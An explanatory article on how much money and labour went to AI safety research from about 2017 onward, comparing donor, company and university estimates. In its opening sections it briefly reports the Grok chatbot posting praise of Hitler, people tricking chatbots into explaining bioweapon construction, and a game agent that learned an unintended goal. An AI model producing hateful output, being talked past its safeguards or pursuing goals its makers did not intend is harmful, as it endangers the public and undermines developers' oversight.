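# Funding for AI safety research compared with AI capabilities and other catastrophic risks, 2020 to 2023

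## What is being counted, and why are the sums compared?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. The field was small in the early 2020s, and a few people in and around it estimated how much money it received each year and how many people worked in it. They compared the results with spending on making AI more powerful and on other global dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A typical comparison appears in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), a guide for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It puts spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, against billions for advancing AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.

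Such figures can help people choose where to give money or spend a career. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, advises them to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected (meaning they receive few resources), because an extra person can do the most good there. The first people to enter a field tend to take the most promising work, so an extra dollar may do more good on a problem that receives little than on an equally serious one that receives a lot. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, went further and treated the value of extra work as proportional to neglect. That is too strong as a general rule, since a problem can also be short of money because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

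### Accidents, misuse and existential risk

An AI accident is harm that the makers of a system did not intend. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Adolf Hitler. Its engineers had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to follow the tone of the user it was answering. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* points out that nobody at the company wanted this result. Misuse is harm that someone uses an AI system to cause on purpose, for example by tricking a chatbot into explaining how to build a biological weapon. Some dangers fit neither description well. Hilton classes worsening conflict between states as a deliberate risk, although a war can start without anyone having planned it.

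Whether a risk is existential depends on its severity, not its cause. Hilton uses the term for risks of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, uses it for harm that is morally at least as bad as extinction. Grok's outburst was an accident but nowhere near existential. Terrorists could deliberately cause an existential catastrophe by designing a plague with the help of AI.

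Hilton and McAleese both choose what to count by the severity of the potential harm. They count work to reduce existential risk from AI, including that of policy researchers who may worry mainly about misuse or an arms race. Neither separates out accident prevention, so their totals overstate the work on catastrophic accidents alone. The totals also don't measure the much larger body of work on ordinary malfunctions.

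### The narrow and the broad definition of AI safety

On the narrow definition, AI safety is work that aims to reduce extinction-level or similarly severe risks from advanced AI. McAleese used this definition to count researchers, and again to count money in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), which excludes research on the labour market, fairness, privacy and disinformation. On the broad definition, AI safety is work that aims to make AI systems function as intended with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs change or somebody tampers with them), explainability (whether people can find out why it gave a particular output) and bias.

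Some research falls under both. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It could still jump and dodge, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to fetch the coin, because the two had always coincided in training. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. It is minor in a game, but one of the standard ways people expect a catastrophe to happen is for a far more capable system to learn a goal its makers did not intend. McAleese names DeepMind's work on the problem as a contribution to safety in his narrow sense.

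Other research fits only the broad definition. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men. The programs did not work as intended and could harm the people they misclassified, but the study has no bearing on extinction.

Researchers disagree about where the field's boundary should lie. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems belongs to the field. Their definition is even wider than the broad one above because it includes work on misinformation, the theft of artists' work as training data and the private concentration of power. They care about the boundary because it influences who receives funding and whom politicians consult. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025),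 in *AI Safety for Everyone*, add that a field identified with existential risk may lose researchers who care about safe systems but do not share the fear of extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers also suggests how much a narrow count omits. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when some training data are mislabelled. An estimate like McAleese's would include little of that work. They drew mainly on databases of peer-reviewed work and did not cover the online forums where many researchers on existential risk publish, so their sample favours work that only a broad count would include, but it still shows that there is a large literature of this kind.

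The line between safety and capabilities research is also unclear. Leech (2020) gives the example of robustness in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*: a system that breaks whenever its input is noisy is both unsafe and a bad product. Money that a company spends on fixing it could be counted as either safety or capabilities spending when the two are compared.

### Units of money and labour

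A funder commits money when it announces an award and pays it out when it makes the transfer. The recipient then spends it, sometimes years later, on salaries, computing time and rent. Estimates for a single year can differ widely depending on whether they count commitments, payments or spending.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in the period, awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. McAleese cites this grant to explain why the yearly totals in his chart vary so much. Spread evenly, it would come to $2.2 million a year. Some grants are also never paid or have to be returned. The FTX Future Fund depended on a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, and many recipients had to return grants from the preceding three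 months. McAleese left out the fund's grants made after the start of August, and warned that even the remaining total might be too high if the fund had never fulfilled some of its promises. A donation can also be too large for any organisation to use at once. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on AI risk, received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. McAleese left this sum out of his chart, where it would have dwarfed the other amounts.

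Funders also give to each other, so adding up their grants can count the same dollar twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects, got about half its money from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracted those transfers from Open Philanthropy's figure.

Labour is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two researchers who each work 20 hours a week count as one. The FTE figure can be much lower than the headcount. McAleese at first counted ten researchers on the non-technical side of safety at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. One reader told him the figure was about three FTEs, another thought it was at least five, and he settled on four.

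Even after hours are converted, the total depends on whose hours are included. Hilton excluded people who were still training for the work and his own time on the guide. McAleese, using almost the same definition of the field, classed "meta-level work such as this post" as non-technical safety research. Hilton also counted people, while McAleese counted FTEs, so their similar totals, about 300 and about 400, are weaker evidence for each other than they seem.

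Many of the figures are Fermi estimates, rough results obtained by multiplying or adding several guessed quantities. Hilton had one solid number for estimating worldwide spending on AI capabilities, the AI company DeepMind's expenses of about £1 billion in 2020. He guessed that DeepMind made up a tenth of the total, which gave £10 billion. A guess of a twentieth would have given £20 billion. Such an estimate can help distinguish millions from billions, but it cannot support a claim that one sum is 40% larger than another. Leech, whose model multiplies several uncertain percentages, said that its average outputs were "not to be trusted".

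Estimators usually attach a range. Hilton gave his 300 people a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500, meaning he thought it about 90% likely that the true number lay in that range. He based the interval on his own judgement of how wrong he might be, not on the mathematics of random sampling used for confidence intervals in survey statistics. McAleese estimated a range of 99 to 558 technical researchers by setting 95% limits for each organisation, then adding up all the lower limits and all the upper ones. The true total would reach either end only if he had erred in the same direction for nearly every organisation. The range is therefore too wide if his errors were independent, but it may be too narrow if they shared a cause, such as a definition that is too strict throughout.

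### Three funding levels

Spending on a risk can mean what donors give, what governments set aside for it, or all spending that reduces it, even incidentally. The table separates these levels, with McAleese's examples for AI safety and 80,000 Hours' annual figures for climate change as of 2024.

| Funding level | What it takes in | Example in AI safety | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funding | Grants and donations from foundations and individuals | Open Philanthropy's grants to research groups | $6–10 billion |
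| Dedicated public spending | Government money for programmes that target the risk | A US National Science Foundation programme, $20 million over 2023 and 2024 | Tens of billions of dollars in US government grants alone |
| All spending that bears on the risk | Both of the above, company spending, and money with another main purpose that also lowers the risk | Safety teams inside AI companies, university research on robustness | About $1.6 trillion |

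The highest figure for climate funding is at least 160 times the lowest. Comparing philanthropic grants for AI safety with all climate finance increases the ratio by that factor, regardless of how neglected AI safety is.

Comparisons between other risks also depend on whether they count philanthropic or total spending. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention is $1 billion a year, which means climate change receives six to ten times as much from donors. It estimates that total spending against worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion, which means climate change receives at least 160 times as much overall. Part of this larger gap comes from definitions, because total climate finance includes solar farms that investors build for profit, while the pandemic figure covers only efforts to reduce the chance of the worst outbreaks.

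Some money could be counted in more than one row. Of the National Science Foundation's $20 million, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. To avoid double counting, that $5 million belongs only under philanthropy.

### Who made the estimates

Most of the people who estimated funding and staff numbers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how money and working time can do the most good. Many of its members came to rank preventing existential catastrophe among the highest priorities, and its donors paid for much of the work that the narrow definition covers.

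80,000 Hours belongs to the movement. It ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, and its *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* offers free individual advice to people who want to contribute. Hilton was a research analyst there and had earlier worked for the British government. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced Todd to data on how much ill health different medical treatments prevent per dollar, which eventually led Todd to found 80,000 Hours. Ord's book *The Precipice* put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. Stephen McAleese published his counts on the movement's online forum and wrote that he would like to see "a large and thriving community of people working on AI safety". Gavin Leech was a doctoral student when he estimated the contribution of universities, and he declared this as a conflict of interest. When he sought money for a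 later survey of the field (Leech 2024, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*), Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, planned to contribute $5,000.

These people wanted the field to grow, and low figures helped recruit people to it. Leech recalled that earlier estimates had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. 80,000 Hours (2020) said that arguments for working on AI had redirected millions of dollars in philanthropic spending and many careers.

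None of this makes the numbers wrong. McAleese published his tables row by row and changed many entries when readers objected. Leech concluded that the figures that had persuaded him were too low, a finding unlikely to help recruitment. A stake in the result matters more when choosing what to count, because a strict definition makes the field look small even when the arithmetic is correct. Hilton acknowledged that his definition was strict and made the people he counted more likely to come from within effective altruism. McAleese concentrated on the movement's funds and the leading AI companies. Neither count would include an engineer who uses a government grant to make medical software more reliable.

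Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory instead counted research papers, using an automated classifier and a broad definition of AI safety. The observatory is part of the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where McAleese counted ten researchers in his tally of the field. A reader replied that well under ten of the center's people focused on safety.

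## How much did donors give to AI safety?

### Estimates for 2017 to 2020

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017), which Seb Farquhar first published on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, is an early attempt to add up the field's money. Farquhar estimated what each organisation spent on reducing existential risk from machines more intelligent than people. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all of this work and spent $1.75 million between them. For 2016, he found more than 50 organisations and about $6.6 million in spending.

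Later writers usually quote Farquhar's figure for 2017 as $9 million, though *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gives $9.09 million. The figure was a forecast he made in February 2017, and he called his data for that year "a very loose guess". His post also gives a higher total of $10.5 million. Most of the difference seems to come from a $1 million guess for the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills. The budgets he listed for 2017 add up to about $10.1 million with that guess and $9.1 million without it.

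About $2.1 million of this paid for safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. That leaves roughly $7 million for non-profits and universities, which is a fairer comparison with later donor totals. Farquhar also tried to count money when the work took place rather than when a funder announced the grant. For grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, he assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Most later estimates omit this adjustment, which matters more as grants get larger.

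80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that donors gave $40 million in 2019. The charity averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019 and added a guess for everybody else. To make the guess, it roughly tallied the medium-sized donors it knew about, put all other donations to long-term causes and to building the effective altruism movement at $30 million a year, and divided that sum between causes by impression. It did not publish AI's share, so readers cannot tell how much of the $40 million is a guess. It left out donors who did not give as part of the effective altruism movement, and it advised readers to treat all the figures as "extremely rough".

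Averaging over three years was sensible, because Open Philanthropy often pays for three or more years of work at once, but it only partly corrects for longer grants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*. That grant alone exceeds the $40 million. If 80,000 Hours counted all of it as AI safety, its average includes $18 million a year for a centre that was due to get $11 million a year and that also studies other security risks.

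Ord's estimate for 2020 was $10 million to $50 million. It appeared in a book published that year, so it cannot be based on a full year of grants. A fivefold range seems reasonable given how little of the funding anyone had counted by then.

### Where the $50 million comes from

Many readers will know the field's funding from one figure, the "around $50 million" for 2020 in Hilton's guide. Hilton gives no source or calculation for it. In the summary that 80,000 Hours published to announce the guide, the sentence comparing this figure with the billions spent on capabilities has a note, but the note covers only the capabilities spending.

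The $50 million estimate for 2020 could be the top of Ord's range, or the $40 million for 2019 plus a year's growth. It could also come from a source older than both. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a 2019 statement by 80,000 Hours that "less than $50 million per year" went to AI safety or to work on the worst biological risks. If that is the source, an upper limit for 2019 became a central estimate for 2020.

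The note also contains a multiple that is inconsistent with the $50 million figure. Hilton writes that capabilities spending of only $1 billion would still be around 100 times the amount spent on reducing risks from AI, but $1 billion is 20 times $50 million. It is 100 times $10 million, the bottom of Ord's range and the annual funding figure in Wiblin's earlier 80,000 Hours profile of the problem. Perhaps the multiple comes from an older draft.

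80,000 Hours later raised its estimate of the number of people in the field from 300 to 400 but kept the $50 million figure for 2020. Qureshi (2025) announced the guide's replacement in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. As a guess for 2020, $50 million is plausible, since it falls between the $40 million for 2019 and the roughly $80 million that the main funds awarded in 2023. It supports only the rough claim that donors gave tens of millions of dollars.

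### McAleese's count of grants

McAleese added up each year's AI safety grants from the databases that the main funders publish.

McAleese included four funds. Open Philanthropy mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. His total for that fund also includes Lightspeed Grants, a smaller scheme that Tallinn also backed. The other two were the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. A category called "Other" included large one-off gifts.

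McAleese left out Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, because it was smaller and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. He also left most small donors out of the chart and estimated their giving separately. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, donated $22.7 million in 2021. About 10% of that went to charities concerned with the long-term future, and he guessed that $1 million a year reached AI safety. He estimated that other individual donors gave $1 million a year or more.

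Classifying the grants took more judgement. McAleese used the narrow definition, but he gives no rule for applying it to individual grants, and some of his classifications are generous. His examples of AI safety grants from the FTX Future Fund include $5 million to the non-profit Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models, and $30,000 for robustness prizes at a computer vision conference. His examples for Open Philanthropy in 2023 include $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. A stricter reader might exclude that amount, which was 15% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year.

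The Long-Term Future Fund also pays for work on pandemics and other risks, so McAleese counted a fixed share of its grants as AI safety funding. The fund granted $6.67 million in 2023, and he estimated that about two-thirds of its grants concerned AI safety, or $4.3 million. His figures imply a share of about half over the fund's whole life and about three-quarters in 2024.

Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023. Two-thirds of the fund's grants went to AI safety, so McAleese's chart would have counted about $2 million twice that year if he had not subtracted such payments. He mentions no similar correction for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also donated to the Long-Term Future Fund. The error is small, because all institutional donors other than Open Philanthropy supplied only about a tenth of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022.

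McAleese presented the yearly series as a bar chart. The table below lists amounts that he and the funders gave as numbers, along with the two earlier estimates for 2020.

| Year | Donor or estimator | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ord's estimate | $10–50 million | All spending on AI risk |
| 2020 | Hilton's estimate | About $50 million | All spending on the worst AI risks |
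| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $11 million | One five-year grant, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| 2021 | Two individual donors | $19.6 million | Gifts to MIRI |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $32 million | AI safety grants from February to 1 August |
| 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $18 million | Grants to all causes |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $46 million | AI safety grants |
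| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | AI safety grants |
| 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | AI safety grants |

The rows for 2021 and 2022 omit most of what Open Philanthropy gave. The rows for 2023 cover all the main funds still operating and total $80.3 million. If the $46 million still includes the $3.1 million payment to the Long-Term Future Fund, the total drops to about $77 million. Small donors would add perhaps $2 million. Longview expected to advise on more than $10 million of giving to all causes that year, so it could add at most about $10 million. Donors therefore gave between $77 million and a little over $90 million in 2023.

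The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements provide a rough check on McAleese's second-largest number, $30 million for the fund's AI safety grants. The fund gave $21 million to all causes in the first half of 2023 and expected to give another $9 million to $21 million in the second half, which would bring the total to between $30 million and $42 million. If the total was only $30 million, McAleese's number is too high, because some of the money went to other causes. In 2024, about two-thirds of the fund's grants went to AI safety.

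About 95% of the $80.3 million came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so most of it came from Moskovitz and Tallinn. A decision by one donor can therefore noticeably change the field's total funding.

### What a five-year grant does to the series

Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, but its median grant was about $257,000. A few very large grants therefore determine whether a year's total is high or low, which makes it risky to estimate the total before the year ends. In July 2023, McAleese projected that the main funders would give about 30% less than in 2022, but others who followed the field thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving.

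The $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which McAleese's chart puts in 2021, shows the size of the effect. McAleese also calculated an exponential moving average to smooth out such jumps. In this method each year's smoothed value is a weighted mix of that year's actual grants and the previous year's smoothed value:

smoothed value = α × this year's grants + (1 − α) × last year's smoothed value

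The weight α is 2/(N + 1), where N is the number of years the average is meant to cover. McAleese first used 0.33, which corresponds to five years. After a reader questioned the formula, he settled on four years, which gives 0.4. The next table shows the result of each treatment for the Berkeley grant alone, in millions of dollars, assuming the grant's five years began in 2021.

| Treatment of the $11 million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
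|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the year of award | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over five years | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Moving average with α = 0.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Spreading the grant evenly takes $8.8 million off the total for 2021 and adds $2.2 million to 2022. This shifts the change between the two years by $11 million, nearly as much as the average annual increase across McAleese's chart, about $13 million. An apparent rise or fall between two neighbouring bars may therefore only reflect the date on one contract. The moving average helps, but it still places almost two-thirds of the money in the first two years.

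Spreading out older grants also adds to the annual totals. If the $55 million for the Georgetown centre belongs in the series, spreading it adds $11 million to each year from 2020 to 2023. Together, the two grants would raise Open Philanthropy's 2023 figure from $46 million to about $59 million, before any reduction for multi-year grants it awarded that year.

This affects averages over several years much less. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy has given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017. That is $48 million a year if the total runs to the end of 2023, or $42 million if it runs to the end of 2024. Either way, the $46 million for 2023 was close to average.

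### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, nine months before the FTX exchange went bankrupt. McAleese's post gives two amounts for the fund's AI safety grants, $20 million from February to June and $32 million up to the start of August. The $32 million figure comes from the fund's grant database and is the one in his chart.

If both are right, the fund awarded about $12 million in July, three times its earlier monthly average of $4 million. A new fund could do that with a few very large grants. But he gives no source for the $20 million figure, so it may come from a different list.

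McAleese left out grants made after the August cut-off because many recipients had to return them. The $32 million total is therefore lower than the amount promised, though researchers may have got to use less than that total.

The fund gave $32 million in six months, a faster rate than Open Philanthropy's in 2023, and even this truncated total makes it one of the largest funders in the field. Its collapse also ended expected future grants, potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all causes concerned with the long-term future. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made up some of the loss. It gave about $18 million to all causes in 2022 and $30 million to AI safety alone in 2023, so its AI safety grants rose by at least $12 million.

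### The Future of Life Institute's $665 million

McAleese's chart leaves out a gift to the Future of Life Institute that was nearly twice as large as everything Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017. The risk of double counting is a better reason than the gift's size for leaving it out. The institute makes grants itself, so a series that included both the gift in 2021 and the institute's grants in later years would count the same dollars twice. The institute has also contributed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, so including those rounds could count some of the money again.

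How much the gift adds to funding in any one year depends on how much cash the institute could get for the cryptocurrency and how quickly it spent the money. One of McAleese's readers assumed that it could raise $300 million and would distribute it over ten years, or $30 million a year. Another doubted that it would spend close to that much in 2024. McAleese later estimated the institute's 2024 grants at $5 million, based on the programmes it had announced, which suggests the second reader was right.

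He was less consistent with smaller gifts. His "Other" category includes about $15 million in cryptocurrency for MIRI and $25 million for the Future of Life Institute. MIRI does research itself, so its gift funds research, even if the work takes years. But the Future of Life Institute is a grantmaker, and the argument for leaving out the $665 million it received also applies to the $25 million.

### Donor totals since 2024

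McAleese's total for 2024 is $111.2 million, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation's programme and $12.9 million from two grant schemes that AI companies set up. Donors gave the other $88.3 million: $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, and $7.5 million from the Future of Life Institute, the crowdfunding platform Manifund and others.

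The apparent growth from $80.3 million in 2023 comes entirely from counting more funders in 2024. The three funds counted in both years gave $80.8 million in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Open Philanthropy's grants rose by $17.6 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell by $16.8 million.

Giving then rose steeply. The table shows the main donors' grants in 2025 and what they seemed likely, as of mid-2026, to give that year. The figures combine public grant lists, the funders' announcements and extrapolations from them.

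| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
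| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million |
| **Sum** | **$541 million** | **$1.78 billion** |

By these figures, donors gave about six times as much in 2025 as McAleese counted for 2024. Some of that increase comes from a change in method. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving adds up the public grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, so it may include projects that McAleese would have excluded. It also leaves out any grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish. McAleese's list did not include Longview, whose $60 million in 2025 was more than double its 2024 figure. Adding Longview to 2024 would raise that year's total by up to $30 million. Even then, donors would have given more than four times as much in 2025, which is too large an increase for these differences to explain fully.

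The sums also contain some double counting. Coefficient Giving has donated to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants in 2026. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, gets its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Both are small compared with the total. Longview is harder to account for because it mainly advises other donors on which grants to make, and their money could appear elsewhere in the table.

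The 2026 column is much less reliable than the 2025 column. Longview's website reported $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million the following June, and the $350 million estimate doubles that increase. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million is a guess at the share for AI safety. Its AI programme covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so much of the money may fall outside the narrow definition. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, planned to donate $100 million in 2026, but it also funds work on animal welfare and democracy.

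Forecasts like this have been wrong before. The reader who expected $30 million a year from the Future of Life Institute also forecast the rest of the field's funding for 2024. The forecasts for the donors on that list added up to $134 million, about 50% more than the $88.3 million McAleese later found.

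## How much did companies, universities and governments spend on AI safety?

The $77 million to $90 million that donors gave in 2023 excludes safety work that organisations funded themselves. OpenAI pays its safety researchers from investment and revenue, so there is no grant record. Universities pay professors from fees and general public funding, and a doctoral student working on making AI systems reliable may have a scholarship open to any science. Governments publish their research awards, but McAleese's chart mainly covers the big donors.

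For 2023, he separately estimated the missing money at about $32 million from companies and $11 million from universities and public science funding. Both figures depend on guesses that are easy to change.

### McAleese's company model

McAleese estimated what it would cost to run the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up with 21 employees, if they were non-profits. For each company, he multiplied a guessed team size by a guessed salary, then doubled the result to cover costs beyond pay. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30%, and offices, travel and computing add more. He took the factor of two from the tax returns of two safety non-profits, MIRI, which spent 1.6 times its wage bill in total, and Redwood Research, which spent 3.3 times.

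McAleese guessed that OpenAI had a team of 5 to 20 people and paid a salary of $290,000. He doubled the salary to $580,000, then rounded that to $600,000. At that rate, a team of 12.5 people, the midpoint of his range, would cost $7.5 million a year. The next table shows the same calculation for each company alongside McAleese's own ranges.

| Company | Safety team | Cost per person | Cost of a mid-sized team | McAleese's range |
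|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $5.0 million | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $7.5 million | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $15.0 million | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $3.0 million | $1.2–5.5 million |
| **Total** | 25–95 | | $30.5 million | $19–54 million |

The simple total of $30.5 million is close to McAleese's estimate of $32 million, which he calculated with an online tool that draws random values from each range and averages the results.

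His overall range is probably too narrow. The lower ends of the four company ranges add up to $11.9 million and the upper ends to $72.5 million. The tool's range is narrower because it treats the guesses as independent, so a high draw for one company is often offset by a low draw for another. But as with his headcount, his errors probably share a cause, such as too strict a definition of safety or a wrong factor of two.

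Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the model | Total |
|---|---|
| None | $30.5 million |
| Anthropic's $360,000 salary doubled exactly, to $720,000 | $33.5 million |
| MIRI's ratio of expenses to wages (1.6) for every company | $24.4 million |
| Redwood Research's ratio (3.3) for every company | $50.3 million |
| 25 people at OpenAI | $38.0 million |
| Every team at the top of its range | $48.5 million |
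| An extra $1 million of computing per researcher | $90.5 million |

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had a larger team. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that about 25 people remained on the company's Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. That team worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, while other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of the company's current products.

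Computing could change the total far more than salaries could. McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low because the factor of two allows only for as much computing as small non-profits buy. His mid-sized teams add up to 60 people, so every extra $100,000 of computing per researcher adds $6 million. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent on computing per researcher in 2023.

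Recent figures suggest that a model based on salaries no longer works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, as much as McAleese assumed for the total cost of an OpenAI employee. This doesn't correct the old estimate, because OpenAI pays less than list price for its own product and researchers had no comparable tools in 2023, but an estimate for 2026 would have to start from the cost of computing.

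The model also covers only four companies and uses the narrow definition of safety. A reader who replied to *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* was installing AI tools in hospital radiology clinics. His team had to build more models to catch unusual scans and to check that an image showed the right body part. He thought every major company deploying such systems had similar problems. Such work counts as safety spending under the broad definition. Nobody has added up the total, but it may well exceed $32 million.

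### University research

Leech's 2020 essay argues that university researchers may contribute as much to AI safety as the specialists do, although few of them are trying to. Some work on making AI more capable also makes today's systems safer, and some of that work may help people control far more advanced systems. Universities employ so many AI researchers that even if only a small fraction do relevant work, their contribution could match that of the specialists.

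Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. He then estimated what share of their work is relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work aimed at capabilities, and S is the share aimed at the safety of current systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also improves current safety. SL is the fraction of work on current safety that also helps with the long-term problem. Finally, Leech cut the result by 80%, assuming that work on a neighbouring topic achieves a fifth as much as work aimed directly at advanced AI.

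As an invented example, suppose C is 80%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.6%. With 93,500 academics, the middle of Leech's range, that makes about 560 people, or 112 after the discount. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* cites a review of the specialist literature that featured about 110 researchers in 2019. Academia's discounted contribution would therefore match the specialists' if only about one part in 170 of academic AI work were relevant.

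SL appears in both terms, so the whole estimate scales with it. If nothing learned from current systems carries over to advanced ones, the academic contribution is zero however many academics there are. Leech had some evidence that such knowledge does carry over. Six of eleven proposals for making advanced AI safe relied on transparency, the ability to inspect what a system has learned, which many academics already worked on. He left out social scientists, company researchers and professors' influence on students and policy, all of which would raise the estimate.

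His readers mostly criticized the 80% discount. One thought the core problems need people deliberately working on them, and guessed that specialists did about 70% of the useful work. With the invented values above, that implies a discount of about 92%. Another guessed that perhaps 10% is lost when researchers do not know why their topic matters for the long term, but he would not have been very surprised by 98%. A 10% discount would reduce the 560 people to 505, and a 98% discount would reduce them to 11.

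*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores research fields out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety, which gives a rough idea of how such a discount might vary by topic. Robustness against unfamiliar inputs, a popular academic subject, gets 1, and agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, gets 3. Taken literally, these scores imply a discount of about two-thirds for robustness relative to agent foundations, which is milder than Leech's. But the scores are openly subjective, and a 3 need not mean three times as much help as a 1.

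McAleese also modeled how much universities contributed, and his estimates ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The lower end counts only academics connected with effective altruism, and the upper end includes the wider university contribution. He chose about $1 million as a conservative best guess.

Much of the disagreement arises because Leech and McAleese wanted to measure different things. Leech asked how much academic work helps AI safety, whatever its purpose or source of funding. McAleese asked how much money from outside the movement pays academics to do AI safety research proper. He believed that donors such as Open Philanthropy already funded most of the university groups doing this research, so his chart already included that money. Leech avoided the same double counting by treating specialist university groups as part of the specialist field. Nearly everyone left in his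 count works on a neighbouring topic, and McAleese's best guess leaves them out.

The discount also makes it hard to turn Leech's result into dollars. Donors gave an estimated $40 million to AI safety in 2019. If academic work was worth as much as that after an 80% discount, and an academic costs as much as a specialist, universities must have spent five times as much, or $200 million. The academic contribution could mean either the $200 million spent or the $40 million that the same work would have cost if specialists had done it.

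McAleese's estimate of $1 million looks low even by his own figures. He notes that the US National Science Foundation's main scholarship scheme supports about 2,000 graduate students a year for roughly $98 million, or $49,000 each. At that rate, $1 million would support about twenty students. The scheme covers many subjects besides computer science, so it may fund fewer than twenty students in AI safety, but it is only one scheme in one country.

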